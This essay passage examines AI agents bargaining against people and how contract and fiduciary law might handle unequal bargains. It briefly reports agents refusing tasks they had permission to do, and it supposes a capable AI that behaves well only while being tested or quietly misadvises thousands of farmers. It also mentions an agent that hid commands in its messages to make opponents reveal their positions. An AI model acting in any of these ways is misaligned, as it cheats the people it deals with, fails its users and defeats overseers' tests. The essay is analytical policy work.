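Anthropic asked the employees to rate how fair each deal was on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus scored 4.05 on average, and those made by Haiku scored 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

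That is too few people to conclude that they couldn't tell the difference at all. Preferring Haiku's results needn't be a mistake either, since the two agents often bought and sold different things, and someone might willingly give up a few dollars to get the right snowboard. The fairness ratings are harder to dismiss. The employees had already seen the results of all four markets, so they could have noticed that the same item sold for different prices. In an ordinary market they would have seen only one price and had even less reason to suspect anything.

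Vaccaro and colleagues had the AI agents rate how satisfied they were after each negotiation. The agent that took the most value ranked in the bottom 4% of the competition for its opponents' satisfaction. It hid commands in its messages that got other agents to reveal their positions. The overall winner also took a lot of value, but it ranked in the 97th percentile for its opponents' satisfaction, perhaps partly because it created more total value than nearly any other agent and so left more for the other side.

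In the same competition, 259 people negotiated with the agents, 1,550 times in total. Their ratings correlated moderately with the AI ratings (0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so the AI ratings give some indication of how people would feel. An agent can apparently take a large share without annoying the other side if it is pleasant and finds enough value for both. The other side's satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether the terms were fair.

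### Losing without a skilled opponent

Some agents lost money through their own mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the smallest Qwen model in the main tournament went over its budget about 12% of the time as a buyer and sold below cost about 8% of the time. GPT-3.5 did each about 6% of the time. The six strongest models stayed below 3%.

Some buyers with large budgets told the seller how much they had, despite instructions not to reveal it unless necessary. The seller then asked for that amount, even if it was above the retail price, and the buyer paid. Others kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until they ran out of rounds.

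Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts. The largest and smallest average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points. They attribute this to buyers settling too early. But part of the difference would arise anyway, because a buyer with a budget of 80 for a product listed at 100 must get at least 20% off or go without.

Caution can also cost an agent money. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) gave the same bargaining game to people, language models and programs that calculated the most profitable move. The programs often rejected offers, the people made concessions to be fair, and the language models bargained conservatively and accepted most offers. The total surplus could be similar even when behaviour differed greatly.

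These losses matter because they are easier to prevent than losses to a better negotiator. A payment system could refuse any purchase over the agent's budget, however clever the seller is. This limit works like the farmer's maximum rent and can be enforced without understanding the negotiation. But the agent could still pay too much within its budget.

Having many possible trading partners should also protect a weaker party, but only if its agent makes use of them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a Microsoft simulation with up to 100 AI customers and 300 AI businesses. Each customer looked for the lowest price on particular items and amenities, such as flautas at a restaurant with live music. Each market ran five times with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. When each customer received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash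 came close to the best possible result.

But when the customers had to search for themselves, going from three search results to 100 reduced their total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found, and all the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a good one. A business could exploit this by answering first, even if it had no bargaining skill.

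The sellers might not compete, either. Huang and colleagues had three AI sellers with the same costs set prices over ten rounds and let them message each other. Nobody told them to cooperate, and the cheapest seller won each sale. Prices still rose or stayed high in 4 of 15 runs. Three of those 4 were among the five runs where the instructions described the sellers as patient and interested in long-term rewards. A buyer facing such sellers can choose among three of them but may gain very little from having that choice.

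### People against AI systems

There is less evidence about people bargaining with AI, and the results are mixed. *PieArena* (2026) had people and language models negotiate with each other and measured how much each side gained compared with making no deal. In a scenario with dollar payoffs, people gained an average of $79,449 and the models gained $120,551, so people got about 40% of the surplus. In a hiring scenario with 40 sessions, people got about 54%, but the difference from an even split could be due to chance.

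A 40% share is a disadvantage, but it is far more than the farmer's share of about 2% in the soil treatment case, where the farmer gained 2 and the AI gained 97. The hiring result suggests that the advantage depends on the task. A model that haggles well over a price may be worse at working out which parts of a job offer matter to the other side.

### Small stakes and small gaps

Most of the goods in these experiments were imaginary, and the real ones were cheap. The median price in Project Deal was $12, and the traders were colleagues at an AI company who had volunteered. With more at stake, a company would probably try harder to exploit the traders.

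The weaker side could also usually walk away without suffering, so even a bad purchase was voluntary in Olsaretti's sense. Even in Huang and colleagues' experiment, the purchaser's hurry affected only what the supplier knew, not the most the purchaser could pay. The price experiments are therefore much better evidence about unfair terms than about forced choices.

The differences in ability were small, too. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 came from the same company, and both could hold a sensible conversation about a used bike. Zhu and colleagues compared six Qwen models, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest, and found that larger models got better prices as buyers and as sellers. But we can't infer from that trend how a person would do against a system that understood her far better than she understood it.

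If the purchaser never pays more than its maximum, better bargaining alone can raise the supplier's share from 68% to at most 100%. To gain more, the supplier would have to worsen the purchaser's fallback or induce the kind of mistake that the weak models made on their own, such as paying more than they could afford. Smith and colleagues' results on deception suggest that inducing mistakes is the more worrying possibility, at least between AI agents.

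The employees represented by Haiku could also have removed their disadvantage by switching to Opus, but switching agents would not remove the disadvantage of someone facing a party far more capable than any available agent.

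## How contract law tests unequal bargains

Someone who regrets a contract with a much stronger party can ask a court to release her from it. Judges in England, and in countries whose law descends from England's, rarely do this just because the terms are bad. They also consider how the stronger party got her agreement, and they have separate tests for pressure, abused trust and exploited weakness. If her case meets one of these tests, she can usually rescind the contract, which cancels it and requires each side to return what it received.

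### Duress and lawful threats

Duress is illegitimate pressure that makes someone agree to a contract. English judges once limited it to threats against people or their goods, but since the 1970s they have recognised economic duress too. In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), Lord Burrows explains that the claimant must show that:

- the other side applied illegitimate pressure
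- the pressure caused her to agree
- she had no reasonable alternative.

A threat to do something unlawful, such as breaking a contract, normally counts as illegitimate. Kiener and Patterson (2026) describe a similar American test in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*. One of their examples is *Austin Instrument v. Loral*, which New York's highest court decided in 1971. Loral was making radar sets for the US Navy, and Austin threatened to stop delivering parts unless Loral paid more for them. Loral couldn't get the parts elsewhere in time, so it paid, and the court found duress. The same rule would help the investor in the holdup example if it had a contract fixing the price before it bought the machine.

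Duress is much harder to prove if the threat is lawful. Times Travel, a Birmingham travel agency, sold almost nothing but tickets for Pakistan International Airlines, then the only airline with direct flights between the UK and Pakistan. Other agents were claiming unpaid commission from the airline. In September 2012 the airline gave notice that it would end Times Travel's contract, and cut the agency's fortnightly allocation of tickets from 300 to 60, which would soon have put it out of business. The airline offered a new contract, but only if the agency gave up its claims to past commission. It refused to let one of the agency's directors take a draft away to get legal advice. The agency signed, and sued two years later.

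The airline was entitled to end the contract and cut the tickets. The trial judge found that the airline owed commission and that the agency's largest claim, for about £1.2 million, was sound. But he found that the airline had genuinely believed it had a defence to that claim. He let the agency rescind anyway. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and all five Supreme Court judges upheld the reversal.

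Lord Hodge, writing for four of the five justices, found that English courts had treated lawful threats as duress in only two kinds of case. In the first, someone threatens to report a crime by the claimant or a relative. In 1866, for example, the House of Lords released a father from a debt he took on because a bank had implied that it would otherwise prosecute his son for forgery. In the second, someone facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to put the claimant in a weak position, then demands that she drop the claim. The former chairman of a collapsed company did this by obstructing its liquidators with forgery and false evidence until they were running out of time.

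Lord Hodge thought the airline had only made hard-nosed use of its monopoly. Lord Burrows would have found duress if the airline had known it had no defence and had deliberately made the agency more vulnerable. The majority disagreed, so in their view the agency would have lost even if the airline had known it owed the money.

This rule might help the worker whose only remaining employer had ruined her reputation with lies, because the employer used wrongful means to put her in a weak position. But a judge would have to extend the existing cases, which concern people who gave up legal claims. If lawful competition had removed the other employers, she would almost certainly have no case. English judges are therefore closer to Nozick and Wertheimer than to philosophers who look mainly at how much power one side has.

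American courts also refuse to treat bad circumstances alone as duress. In 1938 a Jewish couple sold a Picasso to pay for their escape from fascist Italy. When their estate tried to recover it from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, a federal judge ruled in 2018 that the buyers hadn't caused the pressure on them. (An appeal court later rejected the claim because the family had waited too long.)

Kiener and Patterson defend this focus on the other party's conduct with two cases by the philosopher Tom Dougherty. A man demands entry to the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In one case he threatens to stop coming, and in the other he threatens to spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000, so the owner is under equal pressure in both cases, but only the second threat seems to invalidate his consent. Kiener and Patterson conclude that duress disqualifies the person who used it from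 claiming rights under the contract.

What counts as disqualifying conduct depends on the relationship. Companies may bargain aggressively with each other, but a business that used the same tactics on a consumer might disqualify itself. Companies must also use any legal remedies they have before giving in, which few consumers could realistically do. But this account relies on shared norms, and people have not settled on norms for bargaining with a far more intelligent AI. The consumer standard seems the closest, since the commercial one assumes that both sides can look after themselves.

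Kiener and Patterson would also drop the requirement that the claimant had no reasonable alternative. Suppose a manufacturer urgently needs a part, and its usual supplier demands five times the normal price. Paying would harm the manufacturer about as much as missing a deadline, so it could reasonably refuse, but Kiener and Patterson still consider the demand coercive. A court could keep the requirement if it asked, as Olsaretti does, whether refusing was an acceptable option, instead of whether refusing was worse than paying. The manufacturer would then have no reasonable alternative. It would probably still lose its case in England, because the supplier only threatened not to sell.

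### Undue influence and independent advice

A person can also give up property without being threatened, because someone she trusts abuses that trust. This is undue influence, and the leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*, which the House of Lords decided in 2001. It combined several disputes, mostly about wives who had mortgaged their homes to support their husbands' businesses.

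Direct evidence of undue influence is often hard to find, so judges will presume it if the claimant proves that she placed trust and confidence in the other person and that the transaction calls for an explanation, such as a large gift that affection or ordinary generosity wouldn't explain. The other person must then produce evidence that she decided freely. In some relationships, such as that of solicitor and client, she doesn't have to prove the trust.

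The judges in *Etridge* expected lenders to take precautions even though the banks themselves hadn't influenced the wives. When a wife guarantees her husband's business debts, the bank should normally get confirmation from a solicitor that he has advised her. The solicitor should meet her without her husband, explain the risks in plain language and make clear that she can refuse. Lord Nicholls pointed out that advice doesn't always remove undue influence, because someone can understand what she is doing and still be under another person's influence.

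Ruth would have difficulty using this doctrine because she had no particular reason to trust the AI buyer that exploited her fear of burglars. Her case would be stronger if she had relied on the same AI for years to manage her money and it had then persuaded her to sell it her house cheaply.

Advice can also protect the stronger party more than the weaker one. Once a bank has the solicitor's confirmation, it can usually enforce the mortgage, even if the advice was poor. An AI company could likewise pay for every customer to spend half an hour with a lawyer who explains the contract as well as he can. Such advice would help with an ordinary mortgage, but much less with terms that the lawyer can't understand either.

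### Unconscionability

Ora Lee Williams, a mother of seven on a low income, bought furniture and other goods on credit from a shop in Washington, DC, between 1957 and 1962. The contracts spread each payment across everything she had bought, so she didn't fully own any item until she had paid for all of them. She had paid $1,400 towards goods worth about $1,800 when she fell behind on payments for a new stereo, and the shop tried to repossess everything.

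In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), a federal appeals court held that judges can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. A contract is generally unconscionable if one side lacked a meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether Williams's contracts met this test.

American courts distinguish procedural unconscionability, a problem with how the parties made the contract, from substantive unconscionability, a problem with its terms. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), lists procedural factors such as complex language, too little time to read, unfair surprise and monopoly power. Few courts would find a contract procedurally unconscionable only because it was a standard form.

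Some courts, including California's, use a sliding scale, so the worse the terms are, the less evidence of unfair procedure they require, and vice versa. They still require some of each. Judges usually enforce the deal if a customer freely and knowingly accepted a bad price, and there is little to remedy if she had no choice but got a fair one. The two requirements correspond roughly to whether she agreed voluntarily and whether the other side exploited her.

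Australia's leading case, *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), concerned an elderly couple with limited English who mortgaged a property to guarantee the debts of their son's company. They thought their liability was limited to $50,000 and six months, but it was unlimited. The bank knew that the company was in serious trouble and that their son had arranged the guarantee, but it didn't make sure they understood what they were signing. When the company failed, the bank demanded almost $240,000.

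The High Court set the transaction aside. Under the principal judgments, the bank had to prove that the transaction was fair if the couple were at a special disadvantage in dealing with it, and if this was sufficiently evident to the bank to make it unfair to accept their signatures. English law has a similar doctrine of unconscionable bargains, but the UK Supreme Court says the stronger party must have exploited the weakness in a morally culpable way, and the result must be oppressive. Times Travel didn't rely on this doctrine, although Lord Burrows thought a company's very weak bargaining position might conceivably qualify.

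### Lord Denning's general principle

In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974), the English judge Lord Denning tried to unite these doctrines. Herbert Bundy, an elderly farmer, had mortgaged his farmhouse to his bank to support his son's failing company. Denning argued that duress, undue influence and unconscionable bargains all rest on inequality of bargaining power. He thought judges should release someone from a contract if its terms are very unfair, he had no independent advice, need, ignorance or infirmity gravely impaired his bargaining power, and the other side put undue pressure or influence on him. The other side need not have done anything wrong. The other two judges also released Bundy, but they did so because he had trusted the bank to advise him.

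One of Denning's examples was a salvage case, *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903). The captain of a tug refused to supply a rope to a ship in danger unless he was paid £1,000, and the ship's captain agreed. Only cancelling the contract would have left the tug unpaid, so the judge reduced the price to a reasonable £200.

This resembles Locke's case of the captain who needs an anchor, and the judge's solution fits Faraci's answer to the nonworseness problem. A tug may have no duty to save someone else's property, but if it chooses to do so, a court can limit what it charges. Judges in salvage cases can base the reward on the danger, the value of the property saved, and the skill and expense involved, and they set it high enough to encourage other rescuers. The UK Supreme Court cautions that these cases may depend on special rules of maritime law.

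English judges rejected Denning's general principle. In *National Westminster Bank v Morgan* (1985), Lord Scarman doubted that the law needed it, since Parliament had already restricted many unfair contracts. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2021 that English law has no doctrine of inequality of bargaining power and that regulating such inequality is generally Parliament's job.

An earlier case shows how harsh this can be. The sole distributor of several popular cigarette brands in England sent a customer's consignment to the wrong warehouse, where thieves stole it. The distributor mistakenly believed that the customer had to bear the loss, and threatened to withdraw its credit unless it paid £17,000. The customer paid. The Court of Appeal found no duress, and the distributor kept the money even though it knew by the time of the appeal that the money had never been due.

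Canadian law has moved closer to Denning's view. David Heller earned 400 to 600 Canadian dollars a week delivering food in Ontario through Uber's app. To use the app, he had to click to accept a standard contract that required any dispute to go to arbitration in the Netherlands. According to the summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), the contract didn't mention that starting arbitration would cost him almost 15,000 US dollars, most of his yearly income.

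The court refused to enforce the arbitration clause. The majority's test requires an inequality of bargaining power, meaning that the weaker party "cannot adequately protect their interests in the contracting process", as The Advocate quotes it, and an improvident bargain, one that unduly advantages the stronger party or disadvantages the weaker. The stronger party needn't have knowingly taken advantage of the weaker. The inequality can also come from terms so dense that the two sides don't understand them equally well, which the majority called "cognitive asymmetry". That description would fit the farmer whose rent is whatever her landlord's AI model recommends.

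Two judges objected to the majority's test. Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but on the ground that it denied Heller access to justice. He thought the test would make contracts too uncertain, partly because it doesn't require the stronger party to know that it is taking advantage of the weaker one. Justice Côté wrote that the majority had set the threshold for inequality so low that it was almost meaningless for standard contracts. She would have sent Heller to arbitration if Uber advanced him the fees.

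### A program that accepts a mistaken price

Most of these doctrines depend on what people knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when computers make the contract. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about mistake. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The program's author had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the usual rate, in case it ran short of market data. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's price data. The exchange's software then bought ether for some customers at roughly the fallback price, without any human knowing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

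A party generally can't enforce a contract if it knew that the other side was mistaken about a term. The majority held that when a program trades, the knowledge that counts is the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until it made the contract. B2C2 won because its programmer hadn't expected his fallback price to be accepted only by mistake and hadn't been trying to profit from such a mistake. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He believed that such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

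The majority was considering a program that always gives the same output for the same input. An AI system that learns might find and exploit a weakness in a human's reasoning that its developers never imagined. If only the programmer's knowledge counted, nobody would count as having known about the mistake. Judges could treat the system's own information as its owner's knowledge, but proving what the system had worked out might be difficult. Lord Mance's approach avoids this problem for obvious mistakes, but not for those that no human trader would notice. Canada's test for unconscionability has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on what the stronger party knew.

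### The argument for certainty

Judges who refuse to release people from harsh contracts have a good reason. Suppose a service costs a provider 60 and is worth 72 to a customer. If the provider expects a one in five chance that a court will cancel the contract after it has done the work and leave it unpaid, a price of *p* is worth only 0.8*p* to it. It needs

0.8*p* ≥ 60,

or *p* of at least 75, so there is no deal. A court would usually order the customer to pay something for the work, which makes the problem smaller, but the provider would still have to allow for the cost of a lawsuit.

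The weakest customers would lose most, because their contracts would be the easiest to challenge. Bornschein had the same worry about the very poor. Kiener and Patterson quote Wertheimer, who thinks people in desperate circumstances have good reason to want to be able to give valid consent.

It is also hard to say when a lawful demand is excessive. In a New Zealand case that the UK Supreme Court discusses, three men received an offer of 112 million Australian dollars for their company. One owned 6.2% of it, but the sale needed his approval, and he refused unless each of the others paid him an extra 2 million. The court let him keep the money. One could say that his fair share was 6.2% of the price, or that he was entitled to more because the others could not sell without him. A judge who had to choose would be deciding what counts as fair bargaining, with little law to guide her.

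Legislation can protect weaker parties without making the law uncertain, for example by capping a price or giving customers two weeks to cancel. Lord Hodge's view that Parliament should deal with unequal bargaining power is reasonable if Parliament actually does so, but it does little to help weaker parties if the stronger party has enough influence to stop Parliament from acting.

### When every bargain is unequal

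These doctrines assume that most contracts are acceptable and that judges need to deal only with exceptions. That assumption would fail if a person dealt with AI systems far more capable than herself, because every contract she made with them would involve extreme inequality. If she could cancel any of these contracts for that reason, her promises would be nearly worthless, and AI systems would have little reason to pay her in advance.

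Inequality therefore can't be the whole test, and Canadian law also requires that the bargain be improvident. But if the parties are always unequal, the result depends only on improvidence, and judges become price regulators. The Law of Work explains that the majority in *Heller* was willing to move in this direction. Judges traditionally avoided reviewing terms because they assumed that contracts were private agreements between equals, and they have less reason to hold back when that assumption is weaker.

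As with the soil treatment, it is hard to know what to compare the terms with. Judges often compare them with normal market terms, but if every AI supplier takes nearly all the surplus, doing so will look normal. A judge in a salvage case can estimate what a tug's help should cost, but a judge pricing the soil treatment would have to get most of the information about its cost from the AI.

Making the stronger party prove that the bargain was fair, as in *Amadio*, would help with this because the AI knows more about the contract than the customer does and can better explain it. But the AI may also be the most persuasive party in the courtroom. A judge has more time and practice than the people AI systems persuaded in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. She can also appoint her own experts, but she would be relying on them to spot a problem she couldn't see herself. She could more safely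 enforce limits that don't require her to follow the AI's reasoning, such as a maximum rent or a rule that no contract may take someone's last source of income.

Contract law also deals with one agreement at a time, usually after someone complains, so these tests might miss a gradual series of sales in which each price was defensible.

Finally, a judgment helps the weaker party only if the stronger one has to obey it. The tug's captain had to accept £200 because the state would enforce the court's judgment. If he could have safely ignored it, the ship's captain would in practice still have owed him £1,000. A state that couldn't run without AI owners would have as much trouble enforcing judgments against them as collecting taxes from them.

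## Fiduciary duties on the stronger party

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, lawyer, company director or agent, is legally bound to act loyally in another person's interest. Fiduciaries often know more than the people they serve and control things those people depend on. They may keep these advantages but may not profit from them without permission. In a contract dispute, a judge asks how the stronger party got the weaker one to agree, but when the stronger party is a fiduciary, the judge asks whose interest it served. A fiduciary can owe this duty of loyalty to someone who never agreed to anything, such as a baby who inherits a house.

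Fiduciaries have two main duties. The duty of care requires competent and informed judgement. Lange (2026) emphasises in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that this includes seeking relevant information, so a fiduciary who could have found it and didn't is in breach even if her decision turns out well. The duty of loyalty forbids her to put her own interests, or anyone else's, ahead of the beneficiary's. Loyalty is the more unusual duty, because drivers and shopkeepers must also take reasonable care but don't have to put other people's interests before their own.

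### A trustee who pays a fair price

Suppose a trustee manages land for Nadia and buys it herself for 100, the full market price according to an independent valuer. Nobody threatens or deceives Nadia. Under the self-dealing rule in English law, Nadia can still cancel the sale, unless she gave fully informed consent or the trust document or a court allowed it.

This gives Nadia a choice that ordinary sellers don't have. If the land is equally likely to rise to 130 or fall to 80, she can take it back for 100 if it rises and let the sale stand if it falls.

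| Buyer | Gain if land rises to 130 | Gain if land falls to 80 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 30 | −20 | 5 |
| Trustee | 0 | −20 | −10 |

A sensible trustee therefore won't buy, which is the aim of the rule. As the seller, she decides when to sell, how widely to advertise and what to tell the valuer. If she has heard that a railway is coming and others haven't, a price of 100 may seem fair to them even though the property is worth more. In 1803 Lord Eldon, the judge who did most to establish the rule, explained that no court could find out the truth in most such cases.

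That reasoning works well when the stronger party is cleverer than the judge, because the judge only has to see that the trustee was also the buyer. He doesn't have to work out what the trustee knew or what a fair price would have been, which was so hard to do with the soil treatment.

The rule also prevents some good sales. If the trustee would pay 120 and nobody else would pay more than 100, Nadia could lose 20. Informed consent is meant to allow such sales, but the trustee must first tell Nadia everything relevant. If she can't understand the explanation, the trustee can't get valid consent and shouldn't buy. The stronger party therefore bears the risk that the weaker one won't understand, whereas NameDrop's users bore the risk of not understanding its terms.

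### Giving up the profit

A fiduciary who makes an unauthorised profit from her position must hand it over, even if the beneficiary lost nothing. In *Boardman v Phipps*, a case from the 1960s, a family trust's solicitor and a member of the family bought shares in a company using information they had gained while acting for the trust. They acted honestly and the trust made money too, but the House of Lords still made them give up their profit.

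The leading recent case is the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025). Three men diverted a business opportunity from the companies they worked for and made a net profit of $179 million, according to Mondaq's *Rukhadze judgment a timely reminder of fiduciary duties and the profit rule* (2025). Under the profit rule, such a profit belongs to the beneficiary from the moment the fiduciary makes it. The men argued that they shouldn't have to pay if they could have made the same profit without breaching their duties. All seven justices rejected the appeal. Lord Briggs, writing for the majority, said the rule exists to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation, and that such a defence would weaken the deterrent.

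The men kept about $45 million as an allowance for their work and skill and had to pay the other $134 million plus interest. Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but thought the true rule was narrower. In his view, fiduciaries must not use the beneficiary's property, information or opportunities for themselves, and a judge should ask whether the breach caused the profit.

### Balkin's information fiduciaries

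Jack Balkin (2015), a law professor at Yale, proposed extending fiduciary duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to companies that hold people's data. Doctors, lawyers and accountants learn private things about their clients and may not use that information against them. Balkin argued that companies such as Facebook and Google are in a similar position. He defined an information fiduciary as someone who, because of a relationship, "has taken on special duties with respect to the information they obtain" (quoted in Haupt 2020, *Platforms as Trustees*).

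The idea became popular. The Open Markets Institute's *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won’t Fix Platform Monopolies* reported that a group of Democratic senators had introduced a bill based on it and that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared to endorse it. His apparent support might have suggested that the duties wouldn't burden Facebook much.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen made the best-known objections to the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argue that a company that makes money by collecting data and selling advertising would have to betray either its shareholders or its users, because its directors already owe duties to shareholders under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. They think the proposal is unclear about how much loyalty users would get, and that it could cure "at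 most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms, a claim that *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes and disputes. They also fear that the proposal would make people complacent about the platforms' power and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up monopolies.

Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must already obey laws that reduce profits, and that a law protecting users would be one more. He also saw the duties as adding to competition and privacy law, not replacing them. The first reply seems right about company law, since banks that manage trusts have shareholders too. But a bank can charge for managing a trust without harming the beneficiary, whereas a company paid to influence its users may earn more the worse it treats them. So the conflict Khan and Pozen identified depends more on how a company makes money than on Delaware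 corporate law. As for vagueness, LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* notes that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary, and argues that the idea is more useful as a guide for writing legislation.

### What a loyal assistant would do

AI assistants fit the fiduciary model better than social networks do, because people ask them for advice and let them act on their behalf. Greenwood, in *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, gives the example of Bob, who asks his assistant to buy him a dishwasher. The assistant finds two that cost 400 each. The first is worth 600 to Bob and the second 560, but the second's manufacturer pays the assistant's maker a 20% commission. If the assistant buys the second, the maker earns 80 and Bob gains 160 instead of 200.

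Bob may be happy with this. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes being helpful from being loyal, and mentions a real AI shopping service that receives a 20% commission. Bob's loss is 40, but under the traditional rule the maker would owe him the whole 80, and would still owe it if the two machines were equally good. A fee that Bob knowingly agreed to pay would be fine, just as a lawyer may charge her clients.

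A company can also create a conflict through the instructions it gives its assistant. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that secret instructions from the company could override the user's requests, and recommends training agents to be loyal to the user except where that would break the law.

Lange applies the duty to how developers train and run their systems. He argues that a developer has a conflict of interest if it trains an assistant partly to keep people using it, whether or not anyone is harmed. The developer must remove the conflict if it can. Otherwise it must stop the conflict from affecting decisions, for instance by separating the staff who design the assistant from those responsible for engagement and letting outsiders review the training. If neither works, it must stop the conflicted activity. This is a demanding standard because, in Lange's view, present methods cannot easily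 separate engagement from what the system is trained to do.

Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) puts more weight on disclosure. If payday lenders fund a platform, its assistant should mention this when someone asks about small-business loans. But a user who is told this may not know how much to discount the advice. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) says there are currently no requirements or standard methods for disclosing such conflicts. According to Forkast, it also questions whether disclosure would be enough and calls for a duty of loyalty instead.

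These proposals mostly put the duty on companies. Stanford HAI would apply it to both developers and deployers, the businesses that offer an AI system to users. Lange would have each company answer for what it controls, whether that is setting the training objectives or monitoring and updating the assistant. He leaves open who would be responsible for a model that people run on their own computers. Making the AI system itself a fiduciary would achieve little at present, because it has no property to repay a profit from. It might make sense if AI systems could own property and be sued, as Salib suggests.

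### The bills so far

The North Carolina General Assembly's bill *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026) would bar chatbot providers from processing data or designing their systems "in ways that significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests". It would also require them to prevent emotional dependence and bar them from influencing users against the users' own interests. Users couldn't waive these rights. The bill and a similar one from 2025 were still in committee in June 2026, according to Ungovr's *North Carolina*.

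The bill is weaker than traditional fiduciary law in two respects. It prohibits only significant conflicts of interest, and it lets a user sue only after suffering an "injury in fact". Bob might therefore have no case if the two dishwashers were equally good, though the state's attorney general could still sue. A user who can sue may seek the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

Few bills impose a duty of loyalty. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists nearly 90 state bills and classifies only the earlier North Carolina one that way. In Congress, Senator Mark Warner released a draft in June 2026 that Forkast describes as imposing fiduciary-style duties that users couldn't waive. Nonnecke (2026) explains in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* that other federal proposals would create only a duty of care.

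New Jersey legislators are considering a different approach. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that their bill would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. This could help an injured user more than a duty of loyalty would, since she wouldn't have to show a conflict of interest. It would do less about a hidden commission that leaves the user no worse off.

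### Acting for someone and trading against them

A duty of loyalty makes sense for Bob's assistant, because it acts for him, but not for the AI that tried to get Ruth's house, because it was trading against her.

In the earlier example, the land was worth 60 to its owner and 100 to the stronger party. If the stronger party had to serve the owner's interest when buying the land, it would have to pay the full 100 and would gain nothing. If it paid 80, the profit rule would make it hand over its gain of 20. Either way, it would have no reason to buy. If both sides owed each other loyalty, the buyer would have to insist on paying 100 and the seller on accepting only 60.

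A duty of loyalty on every stronger party would abolish arm's-length bargaining, in which each side looks after itself. Lange doesn't propose this. He points out that employers have power over their workers, but that power alone doesn't make them fiduciaries. The stronger party must also have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the other's interest, and the other must reasonably rely on that undertaking. A contract that denies the undertaking may not remove the duty if the system is designed to invite trust.

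A fiduciary duty helps when a system seems to be an adviser but works for the seller. *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (Loring, 2026) reports that Macy's, an American department store, said people who used its shopping chatbot spent 400% more than other shoppers. Much of the difference may be because keen shoppers are more likely to use the chatbot. Still, if a shop's chatbot presents itself as a neutral adviser, it would be fair to hold the shop to that. A shop whose chatbot clearly presents itself as a salesperson should have to be honest, but not loyal.

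An AI might manage Ruth's money for years and then offer to buy her house. English judges apply a less strict rule when a trustee buys a beneficiary's own interest directly from her. The sale can stand if the trustee proves that the price was fair, that he told her everything relevant and that he didn't take advantage of his position. The same rule could apply to an AI.

Loyalty is harder when the people being served are on opposite sides. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents bargained for both buyers and sellers. A lawyer generally couldn't represent both sides without both clients' informed consent. Separate copies of a model might each serve one person faithfully, but their developer would still decide how hard each one bargained. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

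### Catching a disloyal superior

A client can ask a second lawyer to review the first one's work. But Lange notes that users can't see how a developer trains or tests its assistant, so they can't check that it serves them.

The strict rules are useful here because they often depend on records rather than judgement. An auditor can see that a manufacturer paid a commission without knowing which dishwasher was better. Testers can also give an assistant the same request twice, switching which product carries the commission, and see whether its recommendation changes. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) was an early attempt to test whether agents keep their duties to users. The Loyal Agents project cautions that the results apply only to its 47 scenarios. It also found agents refusing tasks they had permission to do, so an agent can fail its user by being too careful.

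But a far more capable AI might recognise the tests and behave well only during them. It might also be disloyal without anyone paying it, if it had goals of its own. It could advise thousands of farmers to sell slightly too early, and each piece of advice would look reasonable. The developer might notice the pattern by comparing the farmers' cases, which no single farmer could do. As Lange acknowledges, this would require watching users more closely, which gives the developer more power over them.

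If disloyalty is hard to detect, taking away the profit isn't much of a deterrent. Suppose an AI company can make 100 by betraying a client and has a one in five chance of being caught. If it only has to return the money, it keeps an average of 80. To make betrayal unprofitable, a court would have to add a penalty *F* such that

0.2*F* ≥ 0.8 × 100,

or *F* of at least 400. Legal costs and a damaged reputation might supply part of this.

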